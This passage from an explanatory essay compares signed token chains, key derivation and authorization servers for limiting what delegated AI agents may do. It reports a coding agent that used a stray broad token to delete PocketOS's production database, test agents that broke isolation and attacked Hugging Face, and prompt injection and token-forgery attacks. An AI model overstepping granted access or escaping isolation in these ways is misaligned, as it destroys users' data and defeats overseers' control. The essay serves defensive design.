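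A more serious gap is that Asor's first step doesn't specify whose key must have signed the child token. A developer would probably assume it has to be the key of the parent's holder, as Niyikiza requires. But if the software accepted any valid signature, someone with a copy of the root token could write a child token for their own key, and it would pass the remaining checks. The sub-agent has a copy because the root token is part of the chain it presents, so it could write itself a new $500 token and ignore the one it received.

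### Why a child names its parent

The hash in a child token is computed from its parent's exact header and contents, so changing a single character of the parent would change the hash. A signature alone doesn't link the child to a particular parent token, because one agent may hold several tokens under the same key.

Suppose the orchestrating agent has token A for complaints about late deliveries and token B for a product recall, and both allow refunds of up to $500. It derives a $50 token, C, from A. The manager then cancels A. Without the hash, the sub-agent could present C with B as its parent. The signature would be valid because the same key holds both parents, and C's depth, expiry and limits could all fit B. Niyikiza calls this grant-context substitution. The sub-agent's limit doesn't increase, but it can still issue a refund after A is cancelled, and the records link that refund to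 the wrong job. With the hash, the payment service refuses the refund because C contains the fingerprint of A, not B.

Asor describes the danger as someone attaching a child to a broader parent than the real one. But a broader parent would not raise the child's own $50 limit, so Niyikiza's case better shows why the hash is worth including even when all the amounts are correct. Vanadium did something similar in 2016 by making each signature cover the entire chain before it.

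The hash fixes only part of the chain splicing problem that Chhaya described in token exchange. It stops people from joining tokens that don't belong together, but not from delegating to an unsuitable agent. In Chhaya's hospital example, an attacker who controlled the clinical notes agent could sign a valid child token for the report generator, and would need only the generator's public key to do so. The chain would at least show which key had signed the handover. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system in which a handover also requires an explicit rule allowing one type of agent to delegate to another. Somebody has to write those rules in advance, which brings back some central control, but no server has to decide each case.

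### Checking each link or intersecting the grants

Asor and Niyikiza compare each child token with its parent and then test the request against the last token alone. A system can instead test the request against every grant in the chain and allow only what they all permit. Macaroons work this way, because every caveat has to hold. If someone adds "at most $900" to a macaroon that already has "at most $500", the limit stays at $500, and the verifier never needs to compare the two caveats.

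Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a formula for this approach. If K₀ is the set of things that the first party may do and Kₙ is the set for the agent that finally acts, the agent's effective authority is

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

after the removal of any rights that have expired. Tallam, who is at the AI company Kamiwaza, combines the formula with a rule that each set must be a subset of the previous one. When every agent follows that rule, the intersection is simply the last set, Kₙ, so computing it adds nothing to the limits on what the agent may do.

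Tallam enforces the subset rule when an agent delegates, so a component that skipped the check might let through a grant broader than the authority above it. Intersecting the sets later would still limit the grant to that authority.

The intersection can also matter for expiry. Tallam gives each grant a duration and requires only that a child's be no longer than its parent's. An agent with a one-hour grant from noon could create a one-hour child at 12:30, which would appear to last until 1:30. The intersection cuts it off at 1:00, when the parent expires. Niyikiza and Asor compare expiry times rather than durations, so their verifiers would reject this child from the start.

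The faulty refund token shows the drawback of each method. The root allows up to $500 for any customer, and the faulty child allows any amount for customer C-1042. Their intersection allows up to $500 for C-1042, so using the intersection alone would let the legitimate $42 refund through but also allow a refund ten times larger than the orchestrating agent intended. Asor's check refuses both. The customer has to wait for her money, but somebody is likely to notice and fix the error, so refusing both seems better for payments.

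When limits are complicated, intersection is easier to build than comparison. Checking whether a request satisfies two policies is usually simple, but proving that one policy is never broader than another can be very hard. Niyikiza therefore keeps his basic limits simple and requires anyone adding a new type of limit to supply a comparison procedure that always finishes and never accepts a broader child, even if it sometimes rejects a narrower one. *InterSAGE* (2026), which describes a protocol for communication between agents, instead handles each narrowing with a set intersection and a signature check.

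### Software and unfinished proofs

Several of these designs have working software, but most of the evidence comes from their creators. Niyikiza reports that his firm, Tenuo, has implemented software that creates child tokens and fully checks a chain. Asor's library includes sample chains that other developers can use to test their own software. A correct verifier must accept some of these chains and reject others, including those that widen a limit, swap in a different parent or exceed the maximum depth.

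Prakash reports that his system rejected all 600 attacks in a test and verified chains five levels deep in less than a millisecond. Only his chained tokens caught the attacks on the depth limit and the audit record. The results are encouraging for the checking code, but the test would not include attacks that the designer didn't think of.

Formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that a design always has a certain property, is at an earlier stage, and Niyikiza describes it as in progress. He considers his capability condition novel, whereas the other five rest on well-established techniques. He used Alloy, a tool that checks every case up to a chosen size, and found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values. The search could miss an error that appears only with a longer list. Work with a second tool, Z3, is meant to cover numerical limits such as the refund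 amount.

Tallam argues for the five-plane architecture's guarantees but does not formally prove them. In tests of its central decision software, the subset rule held in every trial and each decision took a few microseconds. Tallam leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work.

The rules are still changing. Asor's first version let a child lower a maximum but could not express a minimum that a child could raise, such as a required number of years in a job. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), the draft with the car-rental example, used such a minimum, and Asor added one after Hassan pointed out the omission. Hassan sends the chain in an HTTP header, which carries information about a web request. Niyikiza recommends sending his own tokens in the request body instead, because they are typically 1 to 4 kilobytes each and a chain of two or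 more will often exceed the header size that common web infrastructure accepts.

Asor's draft, like Niyikiza's, is an individual submission, although its header names the WIMSE working group. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey from April, no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace the authority back to the person who first gave it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey from September, still describes token chains of this kind as early proposals that need a shared vocabulary and support from the services that agents call. In the refund example, Niyikiza would express the $500 limit as a "range" on a tool's argument and Asor as a "max" on a named quantity, so a payment service that understood only one format would have to refuse tokens in the other.

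## The case for computing authority from a root secret

In a signed chain, an agent's key is separate from its permissions. The orchestrating agent signs with the same key whether it delegates authority for a $50 refund or a $500 one, and the payment service checks the tokens to see what the agent may grant. McPhillips wants to join the two with AgentEnvelope, which computes a new key for every permission and, in his words, "makes the permission boundary part of the action key itself".

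If this works, a customer's software could compute a key for one message to one person and give it to a bot without sharing the secret used to compute it. A thief who stole the bot's key could only send that message. The customer would only have to back up one secret, since the software could recompute any key from that secret and a description of what the key is for, and no server would have to be online. The two versions of the draft, dated 17 and 31 August 2026, use the same computation, and the second adds the separate legitimacy layer. McPhillips submitted both as informational documents, so they don't aim to become a standard.

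### Turning one secret into many

AgentEnvelope relies on HKDF, a function that produces keys from a secret. Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*, build it from HMAC, the same function that macaroons use. For a 32-byte key, the length AgentEnvelope always requests, it comes down to two lines:

```
PRK = HMAC(salt, IKM)
key = HMAC(PRK, info | 0x01)
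```

The first line mixes the starting secret (IKM, for "input keying material") with a salt, a value that anyone may know. The second combines the result with "info", a description of what the key is for, followed by a counter byte. Longer keys need more rounds, and the counter increases with each round.

Anyone can know the description too, but they can't compute the key without the secret, and a different description gives a key that looks unrelated. As with a macaroon's codes, the computation can't feasibly be reversed, although Krawczyk and Eronen caution that HKDF's security depends on the strength of the underlying hash function. They also warn that HKDF can't make up for a weak starting secret, such as a password. This matters for AgentEnvelope, which publishes each key's description alongside an address computed from that key. An attacker could therefore guess a weak root, compute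 the address and check it against the published one. Neither version of the draft sets rules for generating the root.

### From the root to an address

McPhillips gives the whole path in one line:

```
identityRoot -> domainSeed -> actionEnvelope -> actionSeed -> agentAddress
```

The identity root is the customer's secret. The domain seed is a second secret, for one class of work. In the draft's example the domain is "support-ops", and its description consists mainly of a namespace, a name and a kind, "communication". The software computes the seed like this:

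```
domainSeed = HKDF-SHA256(
  ikm    = identityRoot
  salt   = "agentenvelope-v1"
  info   = canonicalJSON({ purpose: "domain", domainInfo })
  length = 32 bytes )
```

JSON is a text format for structured data, and the same data can be written in it in many ways. The canonical form sorts the field names and removes spaces so that the same description produces the same key. But it keeps lists in their original order, so two envelopes that name the same resources in a different order produce different keys.

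The action envelope describes a single permission in full. The draft's example lets a bot send one message in one customer's thread. Apart from its type and version fields, it contains:

| Part of the envelope | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Bot | "support-sender" |
| Domain | "support-ops", with a hash of the domain's description |
| Action index | 0 |
| Operation | "send-message" |
| Resources | The support channel and the thread for customer-123 |
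| Time window | From 17 August 2026 to the end of the year |
| How the permission lapses | Through both time and use |
| Limits | One use, with enforcement marked "external" |

A second HKDF computation combines the envelope with the domain seed:

```
actionSeed = HKDF-SHA256(
  ikm    = domainSeed
  salt   = "agentenvelope-v1"
  info   = canonicalJSON({ purpose: "action", actionEnvelope })
  length = 32 bytes )
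```

The action seed serves as the bot's private signing key. The software computes the matching public key and hashes it. The last 20 bytes of the hash become the bot's public address, in the format the cryptocurrency Ethereum uses.

The bot would need a different key to delete messages instead of sending them, because changing "send-message" to "delete-message" changes the info in the second formula, and therefore the action seed and the address. The same happens if someone replaces customer-123 with customer-124, moves the closing date into January or raises the limit from one use to two. The bot can't compute any of these other keys, because that requires the domain seed, which its own key doesn't reveal.

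Whoever holds the domain seed can derive a key for any action in that domain, and the domain's description hardly restricts what those actions are. McPhillips requires the software to check, among other things, that the envelope refers to the right domain and lists at least one resource, but not that the operation suits the domain's kind. The holder of the "communication" seed could therefore derive a key for a payment. HKDF does not compare levels of authority, so it can compute a key for a thousand uses as easily as for one. In Niyikiza's signed chains, by contrast, every child has to fit within its parent's limits, and a verifier can check that it does.

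### Nine checks without a network

When a messaging service receives a signed request, it looks up what the signer's address may do in a public action record. The record contains the domain's public description, the envelope, a hash of the envelope and the bot's address. It also contains administrative fields, such as the owner, status and creation time, which are not used to compute the key. The record must not contain any secrets.

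The bot signs its request, which the draft calls a payload. McPhillips lists nine things that the service can then check offline:

1. the record's type and version
2. its status
3. the action index
4. the envelope in canonical form
5. the envelope's hash
6. the hash that the service expected, if it had one in mind
7. whether the permission has lapsed with time
8. the form of the signature
9. the address that the service recovers from the signature

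The last check works because anyone with the signed text can use this kind of signature to calculate the signer's public key, and then the address from that key. If that address matches the one in the record, the bot had the right private key.

None of the nine compares the payload with the operation and resources in the envelope. A private key can sign any text, so a bot whose key is for messaging customer-123 could use it to sign an instruction to delete another customer's thread, and the signature would be valid. The service has to compare the instruction with the envelope and refuse if they don't match, as Asor's enforcement point does in the last of its eight steps. The permission determines which key the bot gets, but once the bot has the key, the limit holds only if the service enforces it, which is also true of a token.

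Use limits have a similar weakness. Changing the limit produces a new key, but a key limited to one use still works after that use. The word "external" in the envelope means that another system must count the uses. McPhillips acknowledges that offline checks can't show whether a use remains, and that a system that needs to detect repeated requests must record earlier ones. Two servers that each work offline could both accept the same signed message.

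### An impostor's record

It is harder for the service to know that an address comes from the customer's root. An attacker with none of the customer's secrets can generate a random private key, copy the support-ops description and the envelope from a genuine record, and write a new record with their own address in it. The hash is correct because the envelope hasn't changed. When the attacker signs a message, the service recovers the attacker's address, which matches the record, and all nine checks pass. The optional expected hash doesn't prevent this because it covers the envelope, not the address.

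The service can't detect the fake by repeating the derivation, because that requires the domain seed. HKDF is one-way, so a stolen bot key doesn't reveal the customer's secrets, but an honest outsider also can't confirm where a key came from. In version 00, McPhillips accurately claims only that the checks show a signature matches a public record and is within its time limit. In version 01, McPhillips writes that they "prove provenance and integrity", but the claim about provenance is too strong unless the service already has reason to trust the record.

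The accompanying software has the same dependence. McPhillips's firm offers an adapter that lets AI agents call AgentEnvelope as a tool. According to the developer's notes in Glama's *agent-envelope-mcp*, an entry in a directory of such adapters, the basic offline check takes the message, the signature and the address the caller expects. It can only confirm that the signature belongs to an address already on the caller's own list. Another tool checks the signature against a record in the firm's hosted vault, which the caller must then trust. That check needs an API key, according to Socket's *agent-envelope-mcp*, a listing for the adapter's August 2026 version.

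Someone who can add records to a list that services trust can add one for their own key, and the services will honour it. Adding an entry is therefore hard to distinguish from issuing a permission, and the list closely resembles an access control list with addresses in place of names. McPhillips says the hosted service "does not create authority" because it never receives the secrets that produce keys, which is true of the keys but does not account for control over the list.

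With the domain seed, the customer's software can check whether any record is genuine by recomputing its address from the envelope. This check can prove a record's origin, which could be useful in an internal audit or when a company suspects that somebody has tampered with its records. A payment service at another company can't run the check unless the customer gives it the seed, which would also let it create every key in the domain.

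The obvious fix is to have the domain's key sign each record. AgentEnvelope already gives every domain its own address, so a service that knew this address could check the signature offline. A similar product, qhermes, also uses HKDF to derive identities from a master seed, according to the vendor's documentation, *Credentials*. The root identity then signs a credential that contains the child's public key, the actions it may perform, an expiry time and its depth in the chain. Any service that knows the root's public key can verify the credential without contacting a server.

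qhermes calls this "issuing a credential", and the name fits. Once a signed record exists, the child's key could be a random number and the proof would be just as good. Derivation would still save the customer from storing and backing up many separate keys, but the authority would come from the signature.

### Public derivation in Bitcoin wallets

Bitcoin wallets show that outsiders can sometimes check a derivation, though this involves a tradeoff. *Hierarchical Deterministic Wallets* (Wuille, 2012), usually known as BIP 32, describes how to derive a tree of keys from one seed. One use is a web shop whose server needs a new payment address for every order. The server is exposed to attack, so the owner doesn't want it to hold the private keys that can spend the money.

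The solution is a type of child key that Wuille calls "normal". Each parent key comes with 32 extra bytes called a chain code, and each child has an index number. The wallet computes

```
I = HMAC-SHA512(chain code, parent public key | index)

child private key = L + parent private key   (mod n)
child public key  = point(L) + parent public key
```

where L is the left half of I, n is a fixed large number and "point" is the operation that turns a private key into a public one. The third line contains no private key. Adding two private keys and converting the sum gives the same result as converting each one and adding the public keys, so the two children match. As Gutoski and Stebila (2015) put it in their abstract, anyone who knows the master public key can generate the child public keys. The shop's server can do so for each order, and an auditor can confirm that an address belongs to the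 shop.

A designer could adapt this for agents by putting the action envelope where the wallet puts the index. A messaging service with the domain's public key and chain code could then compute the correct address for any envelope. It would reject the impostor's record immediately because the address would be wrong.

The same arithmetic also works in reverse. Wuille warns that anyone who has the parent's public key and chain code, plus one normal child's private key, can find the parent's private key. They compute L, which requires no secret except the chain code, and subtract it from the child's key. A shopkeeper who holds all the private keys can accept this risk. But in a system of agents, every bot holds a private key, and every service that checks signatures would have the parent's public key and chain code. A compromised bot that obtained both from any service could take over the whole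 domain.

Wallets avoid this with "hardened" child keys. Their derivation uses the parent's private key as an input, so nobody can compute the child's public key from public information, and a leaked child key doesn't endanger its parent. AgentEnvelope's keys behave like hardened ones. This seems the right choice because some bot is likely to leak its key, but it gives up the public check.

Bitcoin also has less need for such a check. Whoever has an address's private key controls the coins sent there, regardless of which root the key came from. But a payment service deciding on a refund has to check whether the address has any authority.

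### How a bot gets a key without the root

So far the customer's software has derived each key in advance and given it to the bot. That is awkward for agents that discover what they need in the middle of a job. For these cases McPhillips provides a procedure called mint delegation, in which "minting" means creating a new action key:

1. The domain issuer signs a mint delegate, a permit that sets limits on the operations, resources, times and number of keys that bots may request.
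2. The bot signs a mint request for one particular permission.
3. A mint verifier checks both signatures and whether the request falls within the limits. It also checks that the bot hasn't sent this request before and hasn't exceeded its number of keys, for which it needs stored records.
4. If everything is in order, software computes the new action seed.

The last step uses neither the domain seed nor the root directly. It starts from "mint material", another secret that the customer derives from the root beforehand. With the same salt and length as before, the two computations are:

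```
mintMaterial = HKDF-SHA256(identityRoot,
    info = { purpose: "mint-material", domainHash })

actionSeed   = HKDF-SHA256(mintMaterial,
    info = { purpose: "remote-mint", delegateHash, mintRequest })
```

A bot that asks for a different thread or a longer period gets a different key or none. The issuer can decide the limits once and leave the verifier to apply them. One policy, "any-signed-bot", accepts a request from any bot that can sign it. McPhillips tells issuers who want to restrict access to use a list of permitted addresses instead.

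The procedure keeps the root away from the bot, but the mint material is powerful too. The hosted service is not allowed to hold it, and the hosted minting tool returns a receipt rather than a key, so the final computation has to happen on the customer's side. In notes reproduced by Glama, the developer tells users to keep the mint material in the secret store of the bot's runtime, the program that runs the AI model, and never to show it to the model. This is a sensible precaution, because someone could trick the model into revealing what it has seen.

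It offers much less protection if an attacker gains control of the runtime. The formula for mint material includes the root and the domain but not the delegate, so every bot that mints keys in a domain relies on the same secret. The attacker could skip the third step and compute a key for a request well outside the limits. A careful service would refuse that key, since no trusted record lists its address. But if the attacker also knew another bot's delegate and request, they could compute that bot's existing key, whose address a trusted record may already list. Separate mint material for each delegate would limit the damage to one delegate's keys.

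Minting also doesn't let an agent pass on part of its authority, because neither version of the draft defines a way to derive a narrower key from an action key. An orchestrating agent with a key for refunds of up to $500 can't turn it into a $50 key for its sub-agent, as it could with a token in a signed chain. It can lend the sub-agent its own key, with its full $500 limit, or the sub-agent can submit a mint request and wait for a verifier to approve it.

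## Whether machine speed favours derivation

An agent that exchanges tokens at a server, or sends a request to AgentEnvelope's mint verifier, has to wait for an answer before it can hand over a sub-task, whereas an agent with a signed chain can carry on. Niyikiza argues for leaving the server out because agents call tools in rapid succession, work across organizations and sometimes lose their connection. Only the first of these reasons concerns speed. Spelled out in full, the argument from speed runs as follows:

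1. Machines act before a person can review what they are about to do.
2. People therefore have to set limits beforehand.
3. Nobody knows beforehand which sub-tasks a job will need.
4. The holder of a token should therefore narrow it for each sub-task as the job goes on.

The argument treats the slowness of people as a reason to remove a server, though the server may answer in a fraction of a second. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on how much of the delay comes from people and how much from the server.

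### What people catch when an agent asks

A machine can act faster than its supervisor can review only if it doesn't have to stop for approval. Many coding agents do stop, so speed alone doesn't rule out review. It also matters how much is lost while the agent waits and how well people review its requests.

Nuro runs research agents overnight so that finished work is ready for review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If one of these agents had to request approval at 2 a.m., it could wait hours for a reply.

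Anthropic also published figures on the quality of review in Claude Code, its tool in which an AI model writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. Users approved 97% of the tool's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment through a research vendor, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

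Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The language model that reviews each risky action in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making auto mode the default, and the experiment was artificial. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had none of their own work at risk. A developer with a live database at stake might read more carefully. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the setting, which was equally artificial throughout a session.

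People seem more likely to say no when a tool asks them less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Some of the rejections must have been about quality rather than safety, but approving a plan is close to setting limits in advance, so the difference gives some support to that step of the argument.

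Frequent prompts also lead people to abandon limits altogether. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. The editor's draft *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) describes this pattern as a failure of governance. When a system requires the same check for every action, however minor, people grant broad authority to stop the interruptions.

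Reviewing actions afterwards isn't easy either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, roughly nine a minute. Their message board had been running for more than two days when the attack began. The three investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

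The incident shows how much machines can do before people understand what is happening, but it gives no particular support to signed chains. The agents could post their messages with only the minimal permissions they needed to install software packages, and nothing about this suggests that passing on tokens differently would have stopped them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A smaller incident is more useful here because it depended on a single token. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request. Railway, which hosted the database, has confirmed the outline in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab.

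The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a practice copy of the system. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, it encountered a credential that didn't match, looked for a workaround and found another token in an unrelated file. Abdelwahab writes that this token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent used it to call an old command that deleted a storage volume immediately, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Crane reported that the backups were deleted too. Abdelwahab says they only appeared to be gone, and that Railway recovered all the data.

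A person could have reviewed that request in time only if the system had held it. Limits set beforehand would have worked, and Railway already let customers create a token for a single project or for one environment within it. A token for staging alone could not have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced the broadest token.

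An ordinary issuer could therefore have prevented the damage by issuing a narrower token. A signed chain could have carried the same limit, but it would have worked only if somebody had also removed the broad token from the disk. The agent picked up a token that anyone with a copy could use, and no handover took place, so better rules for handovers would not have helped.

Railway's remedy also exposes a gap in the argument from speed, because a system can delay the consequences of a machine's action instead of setting limits beforehand. The company changed the command so that a deletion now takes effect after 48 hours, like one made from the dashboard. People therefore have two days to notice a deletion, even though the machine still acts in seconds. A payment service could similarly hold large refunds overnight. Delay fails when an action can't wait or when nobody can undo it, as when an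 agent sends customer records to a stranger.

### Limits that leave the sub-tasks open

Staging work is easy to confine because everyone knows in advance which system the agent should touch. Jobs that an agent breaks into parts as it goes are harder to confine, but whoever sets the limits still doesn't need a list of the parts.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes how an issuer could handle such jobs at machine speed. The paper comes from Cloudflare, which sells the kind of network platform the design would run on. Someone first writes a template for each type of task, such as "Reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel." When a run begins, the system takes the overlap between the template, the authority of the person who started the run and that of the agent service, then applies the resource owners' policies. The result is a ceiling for that run, and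 a broker issues a short-lived token to match. Software outside the AI model checks every action against the ceiling and refuses anything the template doesn't mention. The agent can ask for less authority, but getting more requires a newly authorized task.

For the shop, one template could cover complaints by allowing refunds of up to $200, until the end of the day, on orders with an open complaint. The manager writes it once and doesn't need to know which customers will complain or which sub-agent will pay them. Silverlock keeps human approval for exceptional decisions, for the same reason as Bucci and colleagues, and wants people to review the templates later against records of what agents used.

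A ceiling like this still grants more authority than any one sub-task requires. The sub-agent that pays a $42 refund doesn't need authority for $200. Because sub-tasks are unpredictable, the grant has to be narrowed during the job, but that doesn't determine who should narrow it. The agent could sign a narrower token itself, or it could tell the server what the sub-agent needs and receive one. Lombardo used the same unpredictability to argue for a server.

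Other writers also draw conclusions from machine speed that have little to do with derivation. *The Rise Of AI Agents Is Breaking Access Governance*, an opinion article in the trade publication Security Today, uses it to argue for a written statement of each agent's purpose and continuous checks while the agent runs. Bucci and colleagues point out that a person who loses authority halfway through a task stops, whereas an agent with no way to refer the matter to someone carries on. They want systems to check authority at each action. They also want every link to narrow the authority it passes on, because banning the practice altogether would encourage borrowed logins like Carol's. Either a server or a signed chain could meet that last requirement.

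In Claude Code, Anthropic's automated reviewer already checks the work an agent delegates to a sub-agent before the sub-agent starts. It checks then because the sub-agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, when it is hard to tell whether the user wanted it. The reviewer isn't an authorization server, since it allows or blocks actions and issues no tokens, but it shows that a system can make a fresh judgement at each handover without involving a person.

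In tests on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the reviewer let 17% through, or about nine. Anthropic drew some of the 52 from cases in which an attentive employee had refused the action. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Delay over twenty handovers

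If a server can do the narrowing, the argument for letting holders do it depends on how long the server takes. Let *h* be the time a person needs to approve a handover and *s* the time a server needs to reply. Let *d* be the time an agent needs to sign a token plus the time a service needs to check the chain. For *n* handovers in a row, the total delays are *nh*, *ns* and *nd*.

| What happens at each handover | Delay each time | 20 handovers | 1,000 handovers |
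|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves it | 10 seconds (assumed) | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| A server issues a token | 50 milliseconds (assumed) | 1 second | 50 seconds |
| The agent signs and the service checks | 2 milliseconds (partly measured) | 0.04 seconds | 2 seconds |

The figure for local work is based on Prakash's sub-millisecond checks and allows the same time again for signing. The other two figures are illustrations, because Anthropic reports what people approved but not how long they took to approve it, and Niyikiza objects to the round trip to the server without saying how long it takes.

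With these numbers, replacing the person with a server saves 199 of the 200 seconds over twenty handovers. Replacing the server with a signed chain saves just under one more second. Human slowness is the strongest-sounding part of the argument for derivation, but it equally supports any system that sets limits in advance and lets machines apply them, including one with a fast issuer.

The remaining second can still matter, depending on how long an agent works between handovers. If that time is *w*, waiting for the server takes up this share of the job:

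share = s / (w + s)

An AI agent that spends five seconds reading and writing before each handover would lose about 1% of its time waiting for a 50-millisecond reply. An automated workflow that works for only 50 milliseconds before each handover would lose half its time to the same wait. The argument from speed is therefore stronger for simple, fast software than for the AI agents usually given as examples, at least until those agents become much faster.

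Real jobs also differ from a series of identical handovers. An agent that assigns twenty sub-tasks at once can send all twenty requests together and wait about as long as it would for one. One token can usually cover many tool calls, so the server delays only the handover, unless it makes the calls itself, as Sweeney's delegation server does. However, a distant or overloaded server could take far longer than 50 milliseconds. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files within a project without consulting the reviewer so that routine coding doesn't have to wait, which suggests that a central check causes a noticeable delay when the checker is a language model.

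Checking a chain isn't always local either. Under Niyikiza's rules, a proof of possession stays usable for about a minute, so someone who captured one could send it again. For payments and other irreversible actions, he requires the enforcement point to keep a record of the proofs it has accepted. A payment service that runs on many machines must either share that record among them or require each proof to name the one machine it is for. The refund may then need a database lookup, though within the payment service's own network.

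### When the server cannot answer

Derivation has a clearer advantage when the server is down. If a server that issues five-minute tokens fails for twenty minutes, every agent that depends on it will stop within five minutes, and none can start a new handover until the server recovers. Silverlock accepts this consequence. In his design, the components that check actions share one control system and must refuse requests when it fails.

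The tokens at the end of a signed chain can be just as short-lived; Asor recommends a lifetime of seconds to minutes. The orchestrating agent can sign a new token whenever one expires, as long as its own root token is valid. If root tokens last an hour and agents renew them at evenly spread times, a twenty-minute outage would stop a third of the agents from renewing on time. The other two-thirds could keep working and delegating.

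This resilience comes from the hour-long root token as much as from the chain. With a root token of five minutes, every orchestrating agent would also stop within five minutes. Niyikiza notes that systems with unreliable connections may need longer lifetimes and that these give a thief more time. He warns that a 24-hour root token amounts to 24 hours of authority, however narrow its scope. An issuer could provide some of the same resilience by giving known sub-agents longer tokens in advance. But it couldn't do this for a sub-agent discovered during the outage, and the sub-agents would hold the longer tokens instead of the orchestrating agent.

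Poor connectivity favours derivation only when the agent can reach the enforcement point but not the issuer. That seldom happens with online refunds, because an agent that can reach the payment service can usually reach an authorization server too. Devices in the same building fit the condition much better. For example, a warehouse robot might ask a second robot to fetch a part from a locked cage while the site's internet connection is down. The first robot can sign a token for that cage and send it to the second over a local radio link, and the lock can check the token with a stored public key. A faster authorization server would not help, because the robots cannot reach it. Erbsen and colleagues had devices like these in mind for Vanadium.

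Derivation also suits work that crosses organizations, though only partly because it saves time. The IETF's procedure for crossing domains adds two requests at each boundary and a second server that can fail. With a signed chain, the car-rental service in Hassan's example could check the customer's limit itself, but it would first need a reason to trust the key at the root. Niyikiza's draft does not cover how to establish that trust. He also acknowledges that a chain can show another company how the work was divided, which tools the agents use and what their limits are. A token from a server could keep most of that private.

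Many failures of delegation happen entirely inside one company, according to an O'Reilly article whose author is developing a protocol for narrowing tokens at each handover. In one of its examples, a bank's planning agent prepares a daily report with help from one agent that draws charts and another that reviews the text. Neither helper needs the raw account data, but both may get it if nothing narrows their access. The bank has to fix this whether its agents are fast or slow, and they can probably reach the bank's own authorization server easily.

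### A measurement that would decide it

A direct comparison would involve running the same jobs twice with equally narrow tokens, once with a server issuing a token at every handover and once with the agents signing their own. The jobs should include AI agents that take seconds over each step and workflows that take milliseconds, and the experimenters should cut off the server for part of the time.

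They would need to record how much of each job the agents spent waiting for tokens, including the slowest 1% of replies, and how many jobs failed because the server was unreachable. They should also count the handovers that the server rightly refused but a signed chain would have allowed, such as a second refund on the same order. Without that count, the test would measure the delays and failed jobs caused by relying on a server, but not the errors the server prevents. If agents lost 1% of their time and the server stopped even a few duplicate refunds, a shop would have little reason to remove it. If they lost half their time, or the server never refused anything that the limits in the chain allowed, the case for letting holders narrow their own authority would be much stronger.

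## Whether narrower grants contain a misled machine

An AI agent reads its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a complaint for an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports on four language models, each tested with 500 carefully crafted attacks in each of two modes. On average, 91% of attacks succeeded when the agent decided one step at a time, and 79% when it first wrote a plan.

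A narrower token lets the enforcement point refuse some of a misled agent's requests, but it does not make the agent harder to mislead. How much harm these refusals prevent depends on which agent is misled and how closely its token's permissions match its task.

### What a $50 token stops

The valid child token in the refund example allows refunds of up to $50 to customer C-1042 until 12:15 p.m. The shop owes her $42. Hidden text in the order notes could mislead the sub-agent, or the sub-agent could make a mistake.

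| What the sub-agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $500 to C-1042 | Blocked | The limit is $50 |
| Refund $42 to C-2077 | Blocked | The token names another customer |
| Delete C-1042's account | Blocked | The token covers only refunds |
| Refund $42 at 12:20 | Blocked | The token has expired |
| Refund $50 to C-1042 | Allowed | The payment service doesn't know she is owed $42 |
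| Refund $42 to C-1042 twice | Allowed | The token doesn't limit the number of refunds |
| Refund $42 after the shop has sent a replacement | Allowed | The token contains nothing about replacements |

The payment service blocks the first four regardless of the agent's reasons, so an amount the agent invents fails just as one supplied by an attacker does. To stop the double refund, the service needs its own rule, such as one refund per order. A record of used proofs would not stop it, because the sub-agent can sign a fresh proof for its second request.

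Niyikiza concedes in his draft that a token doesn't restrict which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how many times, and he recommends rate limits, logs and monitoring as well. He also concedes that a thief with a holder's private key can use everything in that holder's token until it expires. A payment service that skips its checks makes the token useless, and a root issuer that signs overly broad tokens undermines every chain below them. These last three problems would also defeat a narrow token from an authorization server, so they don't favour either model.

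### When the misled agent sets the limits

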